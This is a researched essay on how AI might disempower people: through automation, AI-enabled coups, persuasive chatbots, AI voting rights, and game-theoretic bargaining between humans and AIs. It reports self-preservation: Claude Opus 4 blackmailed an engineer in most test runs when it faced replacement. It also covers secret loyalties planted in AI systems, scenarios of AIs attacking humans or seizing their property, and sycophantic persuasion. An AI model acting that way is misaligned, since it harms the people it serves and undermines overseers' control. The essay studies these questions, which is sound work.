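Kulveit and colleagues argue that perhaps no human would keep their influence. Companies and ministries would hand one decision after another to machines because each of them gained by it, and their owners and ministers might end up with as little control as everyone else.

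In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the owners to do better. They think governments and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people make money for them, and people can remove them by votes or by force. AI that could do people's jobs would take away the first reason. They call the resulting lack of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", by analogy with states that live on oil. For example, a government that no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, even though many parents would still want human teachers.

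They also expect wealth to become harder to challenge. An investor today has to find gifted people and persuade them to join, and the most gifted often prefer to start their own companies. If anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer, newcomers would lose their advantage in talent, and people who were already rich would probably stay rich.

Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the powerful will not necessarily stop caring about people when they lose the incentive to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rulers with similar resource income can treat their people. Each country had one autocrat for decades from the 1970s and resource income of a little over $8,000 a head. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine accept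 the explanation of Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that Oman's ruler spent money on his people because he feared a revolt. If so, a ruler's fear of people can protect them even when he does not need them. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last once rulers had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many other people to go along with it. AI could remove that need in several ways:

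- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden until armies and ministries depended on them.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons far better than anything their opponents have.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies might take over an automated army by hacking it, and that a group outside any government might build one from scratch.

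In December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers moved slowly, and staff and protesters got in their way. Within about three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, gave some of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that fully obeyed the same orders might have cleared the building before lawmakers could vote.

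The accounts differ on who would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues say it might be no human, Drago and Laine say the owners of capital and AI, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say a single leader or a small group. AI systems that did exactly as they were told would not prevent any of these outcomes, and would make a coup easier. One outcome could also lead to another. If a government no longer needed the public's taxes or labour, the public would find it harder to undo a coup.

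### How much have machines replaced so far?

All these arguments depend on AI replacing people almost completely, or at least in the jobs that give them leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect only partial replacement, with most workers using AI in their existing jobs and the rest able to retrain.

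The evidence so far points more to partial than to complete replacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at about 60 per cent for more than a century. A narrower official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, has been less steady. It was usually above 60 per cent before 2000, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Most of that fall happened before companies could have used today's AI, so it is weak evidence on whether AI is replacing workers.

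Only about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they used AI. In August the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will stop hiring juniors, which is only the first stage of the process they describe.

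Armies have automated some tasks quickly. Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. But people still controlled most of these machines, and the army remained short of soldiers, so even a government that relied heavily on drones could not ignore people who refused to fight. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million Ukrainians were wanted for avoiding the draft.

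Partial automation may give the remaining workers more leverage. Suppose a port replaces 1,000 dockers with cranes that need 50 technicians. Those 50 can close the port by striking if nobody else can repair the cranes, but a strike would cost the owner little if AI could also do the repairs.

But a smaller army is cheaper to buy off. A ruler who pays 100,000 soldiers an extra £10,000 a year each to stay loyal spends £1 billion. If 2,000 drone operators can do the same job, he can pay each an extra £100,000 and spend only £200 million. He can also choose them more carefully, as Bahrain's rulers did by recruiting mainly from one religious community. Most citizens could therefore lose their influence over the army long before it stopped needing people.

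Wages may not give much warning either. Kulveit and colleagues adapt simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, some tasks remain hard to automate, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Rising wages over the next few years could therefore come before either a collapse or lasting prosperity.

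### Votes without leverage

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues against the fear of disempowerment on the grounds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Few of them work and hardly any could fight, yet many democracies treat them generously. Since 2011, with one exception, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent.

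However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Those workers also staff the polling stations, courts and police forces that run elections and enforce the results. If machines did these jobs too, votes would matter only as far as the people controlling the machines were willing to accept the result. Black men in the American South still had a constitutional right to vote after 1890, but it did little for them once state officials decided to stop them from using it.

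If machines did the work and the fighting, elections could survive as a formality after people had lost their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. As long as officials and soldiers still enforce election results, voters can reverse a gradual loss by electing a government that wants to stop it. This is easier early on, though there may be little visible harm to vote against at that stage.

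### What happened to the English aristocracy

Losing power does not always make people poor. Millidge (2025), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. He concludes that owning capital will not protect people's power when AI transforms the economy. But many of these aristocratic families stayed rich. The Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still one of the wealthiest families in Britain. Others had to sell their estates after grain prices fell in the late 1870s, but even they seldom went hungry.

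The aristocrats, however, lost power to people who still depended on others. Factory owners wanted workers, who had to eat and live somewhere, so land and houses kept much of their value. The new rich also wanted secure property rights, and some married into titled families. An economy built around AI systems might have much less use for farms and houses, and more use for the land they occupy.

This makes the comparison more reassuring if human shareholders end up in charge, as Drago and Laine expect. Shareholders would have children, neighbours and property of their own to worry about. If control passes to the AI systems, there is much less reason to expect ordinary people to fare as well as the aristocrats did.

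### Settling rights in advance

Citizens could use the leverage they have now to secure rights and property for later. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to. But this is another commitment problem, since a later government may not need voters enough to keep those taxes.

Timing also matters because some changes are hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but AI companies' political influence as reversible. If he is right, limits on AI will be much easier to impose before hospitals and banks rely on it. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless regard most such limits as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the profits of AI may fall behind countries that do not.

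A right is safer if people can still do something when a government violates it. Many of the proposed remedies would give people money but not that ability.

### Ownership and taxes

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes two ways to share the profits of automation. Giacomo Corneo proposes a public investment fund that would collect and distribute returns on capital, while Julian Le Grand would give every citizen a stake of their own. Norway's oil fund, which Drago and Laine put at more than $300,000 per person, shows how large a public fund can become, though Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil.

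Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would have leverage over them. Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, shows how easily a government can cut such payments. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend because oil revenue had fallen. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no right to the money unless politicians approved it. Voters could still respond, and Walker's successor won in 2018 after promising full payments. Even so, the legislature has paid less than the old formula required in most years since, although the state government still needed its people for almost everything.

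Individual shares might be harder to take away, because seizing them would alarm other shareholders. But people could also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. A ban on sales would prevent this. But citizens would have a say in how companies used AI only if their shares carried votes.

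Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. A 10 per cent tax would raise 10 cents on each $1 worth of tokens a customer used. The cloud company that ran the AI system would check the count, and the money would go to the government of the country where the customer used the system. This would make it harder for an AI company to avoid tax by recording its profits elsewhere.

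A token tax would do less to keep people needed. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company could replace its clerks with AI without paying the tax. The government would still have a reason to want consumers with money to spend, but those consumers would have little leverage if most of that money came from government payments.

### Control of force

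A rule that humans must approve every use of force protects the public if it requires approval from many people who might refuse, preferably people the ruler did not choose. If one loyal officer can approve the orders for 10,000 drones, the public gains almost nothing. Drago and Laine describe a parallel in the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it. Iron weapons let many more people fight, and power spread more widely.

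Governments may also lose control over force too gradually to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that researchers have no formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems and need better ways to detect it. Without such a definition, a government could keep humans in every chain of command without noticing that they simply approve whatever the software recommends.

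Companies that supply military AI can set limits on its use, but they have less leverage if a competitor is ready to replace them. In February 2026 the American defence department demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, though it said its contract had similar limits.

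AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require military AI to obey the law, and want independent experts to check it for secret loyalties. In the rules it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rules cover the company's general models but may not cover its specialized ones, which could include military models.

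A ban on unlawful orders would not stop a government that could change the law first, as Mississippi did in 1890. A ban on helping with any illegitimate seizure of power would cover such cases, but someone would have to decide what counts as illegitimate.

Machines also differ from soldiers in how they would refuse orders. Soldiers decide one by one whether to obey, so a ruler cannot be sure in advance how many will. Copies of the same AI system would tend to all obey or all refuse, and one software update could switch them from one to the other. Using systems from several independent suppliers would make it harder for one person to change them all. Designers could also build a system that nobody could retrain, but then no human could correct it if it refused a lawful order.

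## Do AI systems have political influence of their own?

AI can affect politics as a tool, as when a campaign uses a chatbot to win votes. It can also be a channel that shifts people's opinions without anyone intending it. Or it can be a participant in the decision, with goals of its own that move the outcome away from what its owner and users would have chosen. A goal here means a stable tendency to bring something about, whether or not the system feels anything. A military AI system that refused to fire on protesters would change a political outcome, but if it refused only because its designers had wanted it to, the influence would be theirs. Most of the evidence concerns AI as a tool.

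### Chatbots as campaigners

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 citizens chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). After three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate had risen by 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). That is more than advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. People who opposed the model's candidate moved further towards that candidate, and about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

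The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles and found larger shifts, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The largest shift, more than ten points, was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. They had probably thought less about psychedelics than most Americans had about Trump.

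*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent, but both also made its claims less accurate. Giving the model personal details about the user helped little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

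*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that compared AI with skilled debaters. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the policy again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

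| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's typing speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

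Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

AI can also get people to act. In the same project, people who had talked to an AI model gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while canvassers increased donations by only about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chat of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A movement might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise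 its supporters than to convert its opponents.

These effects would probably be much smaller in a real campaign, because the researchers paid people to have the conversations. If a campaign got 5 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot, and each of them stayed 2 points closer to its position, average opinion would move by only a tenth of a point.

Whether a warning helps seems to depend on what it tells people. They may care more about which side an AI is on than about whether a message comes from an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a message moved 1,601 Americans by about 10 points on average, and telling them that AI had written it made no significant difference. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after a warning that it was biased towards the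 other party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade.

In all these experiments, somebody had told the model what to argue for, so the influence belonged to that person. If an AI company decided which positions its models could defend, the influence would belong to the company. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* quotes a warning from the 19-model study that privileged access to persuasive training could further concentrate power. The study adds that groups with little computing power could use this training too.

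### If persuasion becomes cheap

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a governing elite that can shift public opinion at a cost. To enact either of two policies, A or B, the elite needs the support of at least half the public, and it does not know which policy it will want next year. Suppose getting its way is worth 10 units a year, and moving opinion by x percentage points costs x × x ÷ 50 units. This year it wants A, which 70 per cent of people already support.

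1. If the elite does nothing now, there is an even chance that it will want B next year. It would then have to bring support for A down from 70 to 50 per cent, which costs 8 units. The expected cost is 4.
2. If it brings support for A down to 60 per cent now, it pays 2 units. Going from 60 to 50 next year, if necessary, would cost another 2, so the expected total is 3.

The elite therefore gains by dividing a public that already agrees with it. If 90 per cent of the public supported A, the elite would leave opinion alone, because moving it 40 points would cost 32 units and the policy is worth only 10. But if AI cut the cost of persuasion to a tenth, the same shift would cost 3.2 units, and the elite would gain by dividing the public in advance in this case too.

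This can reverse when the elite takes turns in power with a rival. Because a divided public is cheap for the rival to win over, the elite may try to raise support for its policy too high for the rival to overturn. At the original price, a rival spending 10 units could move opinion about 22 points, so 73 per cent support would be safe. At a tenth of that price, the same spending could move opinion about 71 points, and even unanimous support would not be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, too, both elites return to keeping the public evenly divided when persuasion is very cheap.

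The model assumes that only the elite in power persuades people, that citizens do not grow more suspicious, and that opinion stays where the elite puts it. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the experiment on expert persuaders, where most of AI's effect had disappeared within ten months. An elite would gain little by dividing the public a year in advance if people returned to their earlier views, though it might keep them from doing so by talking to them repeatedly.

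### Shifts that nobody ordered

Chatbots can change people's opinions even when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate answers to neutral questions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, the researchers attribute the shift to leanings that models pick up in training, which affect how they frame a story.

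*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left. It also cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse their users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people do, which could harden views on every side.

If nobody intended a shift in political views, the people it favours are lucky rather than powerful. A company could remove or reverse a model's political lean the next time it trained the model. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports that University of Washington researchers deliberately biased chatbots and found that a few messages were enough to sway people.

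It can be hard to tell whether an AI system's political slant is deliberate or accidental. Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model, as a correction to bias in Wikipedia. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Many pairs were very similar, but where they diverged, Grokipedia's articles tended to be further to the right. This fits Musk's complaint that Wikipedia is too left-wing, but the comparison cannot show how much of the slant xAI intended.

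### AI advice in government

Politicians and officials already consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. Records obtained by New Scientist show that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

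In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He said later that the draft included ideas he had not asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter. The council passed the ordinance unanimously without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT affected the law, but Rosário chose the law's aim and could have deleted the deadline, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT would have tried to keep it.

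Nobody knows how often AI advice changes a decision. Finding out would require comparing similar officials with and without the advice. Some officials may use AI only to justify what they have already decided. Even a slight bias could matter if thousands of officials consulted the same few models, because the models' errors would all be in the same direction.

Governments can also use AI to summarise what the public tells them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favour such uses as long as AI stays at arm's length from formal decisions, but they note that AI summaries often under-represent minority views. A minister who reads only the summary may never learn that a small group objected, which would keep the objection off the agenda even though no one tried to suppress it.

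Some politicians have given AI a formal role or offered to. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, though he remained responsible for it. In 2024 a man ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, as the legal stand-in for a chatbot called VIC. *Synthetic political actors* reports that VIC got 327 votes and that "AI Steve", a similar candidate for the British Parliament, got 179. Takahiro Anno, who used AI to consult voters but did not promise to obey it, got 154,638 votes in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. His party won 11 seats in Japan's lower house in 2026.

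### People who acted for an AI system

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm and often flattering manner. They protested online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite new protests, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

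The users' preference prevailed in 2025, but the company's prevailed in 2026. Users had leverage because they were customers, and they lost most of it as their numbers fell. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o had any tendency to keep itself in service. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, and a model that pleases people will gain defenders whether or not it aims to. A system that did pursue its own survival could gain defenders in the same way.

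Anthropic has gone further towards consulting the models themselves. In November 2025 it promised to preserve every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each one about its preferences before retiring it, though it did not promise to act on the answers. Anthropic said it was doing this because some users value particular models, researchers may want to study them and the models might have welfare. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

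Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. In its interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a blog. But the blog took few resources to provide, and Anthropic's training had helped shape the model's wish. The model could not have done anything if Anthropic had refused, so it had no power in Barry's sense.

Some of the tests give better evidence of goals that nobody intended. In one, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, which said that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. The test shows that a model can use leverage to protect itself, but there is no well-documented case of an AI system pursuing a law or government decision for itself and getting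 it.

### Legal personhood

Legal personhood would give AI systems some formal power, such as the right to own property and make contracts. No country generally treats them as legal persons, and some American states have ruled out doing so, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying or running companies.

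In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said that AI did not need legal personality. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the question again in a 2025 discussion paper. None of these positions binds later legislatures, so a ban on AI legal personality offers little protection if AI systems or their owners gain enough influence to repeal it.

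Legal persons usually cannot vote. Companies can spend money on American elections but can hardly ever vote in them. One reason is that a person who controls several companies could vote several times. This happened in Newark, Delaware, which let companies that owned property vote in a 2018 referendum. One property manager cast 31 votes through different companies, and the city later changed the rule.

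### Votes for beings that can be copied

Software is even easier to multiply than companies. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noted in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that this is a problem for the principle of one person, one vote if AI systems can vote. If there are 1,000 human voters, 1,001 copies of one system would form a majority. If people split 510 to 490, just 21 copies could reverse the result by joining the losing side. Copies would also tend to vote alike, so whoever trained the original might control all their votes.

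*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical future in which AI systems first advise politicians, then gain rights and run for office, until humans are a minority of the electorate. The scenario shows what could go wrong and leaves out the rules that people might adopt to prevent it.

The simplest rule is to give AI systems no vote, but they could still have political influence. If they did most of the work and fighting, they would have effective power without formal power, like the excluded groups that European elites feared in the nineteenth century. They could also influence elections through human voters.

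Another rule would make all copies of a system share one vote, so that nobody gained by copying. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a copy. An owner could make 1,001 slightly different versions and claim a vote for each. Two exact copies might also disagree about everything after ten years in different jobs, but they would still have to share a vote.

A system could instead divide its vote whenever it copied itself. If it made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote. This rule would not stop a company from training new systems from scratch and claiming a whole vote for each. It would also treat AI systems less generously than human parents, who do not give up part of their vote when they have children.

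If all AI systems together held a fixed share of the vote, adding more of them would not reduce humans' share. Suppose they have 250 votes alongside 1,000 human ones, a fifth of the total. If they vote as a bloc, the side they support needs only 376 of the 1,000 human votes to win. A system could also still gain votes by copying itself, because the system with the most copies could take most of the 250.

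A waiting period, like the 18 years that most people wait to vote, would prevent anyone from creating voters just before an election. But an owner could plan ahead, and a new copy of a system that had run for 20 years would have all of that system's memories and might claim its age. Limiting the number of copies would address the problem more directly, if governments could find and count them.

If a law needed separate majorities of humans and of AI systems to pass, AI systems could not outvote people, however many copies existed. However, either group could block changes the other wanted, which would favour whichever group preferred the existing law. The rule would also need a reliable register of who was human, which people could check without relying on the AI systems whose votes the rule limited.

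## Could humans bargain with AI systems more capable than they are?

A rule that protects people from being outvoted works only if AI systems keep following it when they no longer need human consent. They might do so because they gain more from trading with people than from robbing them, because they fear that whoever robs people will rob them next, or because they care what happens to people. Each reason has defenders, and each fails under different conditions.

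### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company may delete or retrain its systems at will, and it has reason to do so even when a system partly shares its goals. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, a replacement that shares 80 per cent is worth much more to the owner. A system that could plan ahead would expect to be replaced. To go on pursuing its own goals, it would have to stop the owner and any government that took the owner's side.

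Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. In each cell below, the first number is what the AIs get and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
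|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both ignored the other.

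The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on assuming that the winner takes over the loser's resources, that war destroys a great deal and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. If attacking a peaceful opponent left the attacker worse off than peace, the dilemma would disappear. The game also leaves out very weak and very strong systems, because people can switch off the weak ones and could not stop the strong ones.

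Threatening to punish AIs would change little, because they already expect deletion. A right not to be deleted might prevent war, but only with some payoffs. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them, but this right moved 1,500 units from humans to AIs that obeyed. The AIs would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from war. Humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

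Now suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from attacking, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AIs alone, but then the AIs would attack. Humans might also withdraw the right later, especially if they thought the AIs would soon be too strong to defeat.

### Making peace worth more than war

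Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But they could make billions of small deals. For example, people might supply an AI system with computing power for its own goals in exchange for a cancer drug. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned, so it would have something to lose and fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably would not need political rights such as the vote.

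Suppose trade adds 250 units a year to each side for as long as both stay peaceful. Over ten years, that raises the value of peace by 2,500, from 3,000 to 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. But if the other side attacks, fighting is still better than being caught unprepared. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side also has to trust the other to stay peaceful.

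Peace also depends on both sides expecting trade to last. With seven years of trade left, the remaining deals are worth 1,750 and peace is worth 4,750, so attacking is again the better option. A side that expected this might attack sooner, so peace could break down while trade was still profitable. That would be less likely if neither side knew when the profits would end.

How long AIs would want to trade with humans depends partly on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can earn 100 units an hour designing drugs. It could inspect a power line in an hour, faster than any person, but a person will do the job for 20 units. The system should hire the person and spend the hour designing drugs. Salib and Goldstein think this could keep people useful long after AI surpasses them at everything.

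But if the system can run another copy of itself for 5 units an hour, it will send the copy. The economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI is limited, but he accepts a similar exception: if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI. Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

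### Would AIs fear being next?

Guive does not assume that AIs will want to trade with people. In the world he imagines, people may do no useful work and live on what they own. AIs with property of their own would not seize human property, because every owner would then wonder who was next. He thinks the same fear keeps other Americans from expropriating Alaska. This fear is weaker when the victims are a clearly distinct group, as Japan's samurai were when they lost their stipends, and humans would be easy to distinguish from AIs.

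In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who produce nothing, which would leave every working AI secure. Assadi replies that working AIs would expect newer ones to make them obsolete, so those with savings would not want such a rule. His reply assumes that AI keeps improving after it has overtaken people, which Filan finds plausible.

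Filan then supposes that the best systems never become obsolete and do 60 per cent of the work, while weaker systems do the rest. Guive thinks the weaker systems might strike or demand higher wages if they saw the best ones rob people. Filan answers that the best systems could take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves, which no human conqueror has been able to do with conquered land. Guive points out that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to leave nothing worth taking. The two agree that nobody knows how well owners will be able to protect computers by then.

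People's treatment of animals is a difficult precedent for Guive's argument, because people do not spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs. He answers that animals cannot understand a trade or respect anyone's property in return. He adds that most people have never thought about what might one day overtake them, whereas AIs could hardly avoid thinking about it. He also does not think people need to understand everything AIs do. For example, Amazon does not take the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he does not understand its contracts or software.

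Amazon is far more powerful than an ice cream seller, but both can use the same courts. Filan suggests that AIs might cooperate in ways that people could not, such as by running accurate simulations of one another before making a deal. They might then respect only the property of those who could do the same. Guive expects that some useful AIs will lack this ability, and that those with it might worry about being excluded in turn by the next advance.

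### What Guive takes from history

Guive regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which one people benefited from taking everything from another. He attributes this to the huge gap in technology between the two and to their never having shared a system of property. He therefore wants AIs to enter the existing system early, while they still need people. A strong and separate society of AIs that suddenly met human society would have much less reason to respect human rules.

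Guive thinks the removal of the Cherokee was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Nations further west could see that the United States broke its treaties, so they had less reason to negotiate and more reason to fight. If he is right, the case also counts against his argument, because the prospect of a bad reputation did not stop Jackson. Guive answers that Jackson and his voters had racist aims that a rational AI need not share. But an AI system could have other unusual aims.

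Jefferson's policy may be a worse sign for humans than Jackson's. As Guive describes it, the United States would have pressed Native nations to take up modern farming and sell most of their land, keeping perhaps a tenth. He thinks this was economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. His argument is against total seizure, so it leaves room for a settlement in which humans lose nine-tenths of what they have. He expects AIs to own most property eventually even without any seizure, because they will earn and invest more.

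One seizure of human property might also lead to others. Filan imagines 200 AIs, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of attempting a seizure. The chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. If one succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Guive finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system they all rely on.

None of this would restrain a single system that could do everything by itself, so Guive's argument depends on AI progress being gradual enough for many systems to coexist. He sees the main danger as AI software that might improve itself in a rapidly accelerating loop. In the model he uses, this happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks that condition is perhaps as likely as not to hold, but he expects shortages of chips and data to slow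 the process, and puts the chance of such rapid acceleration at only 5 to 10 per cent.

In the interview he also guesses that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and about twice that if they did not. These figures are rough, and he revises them as he speaks.

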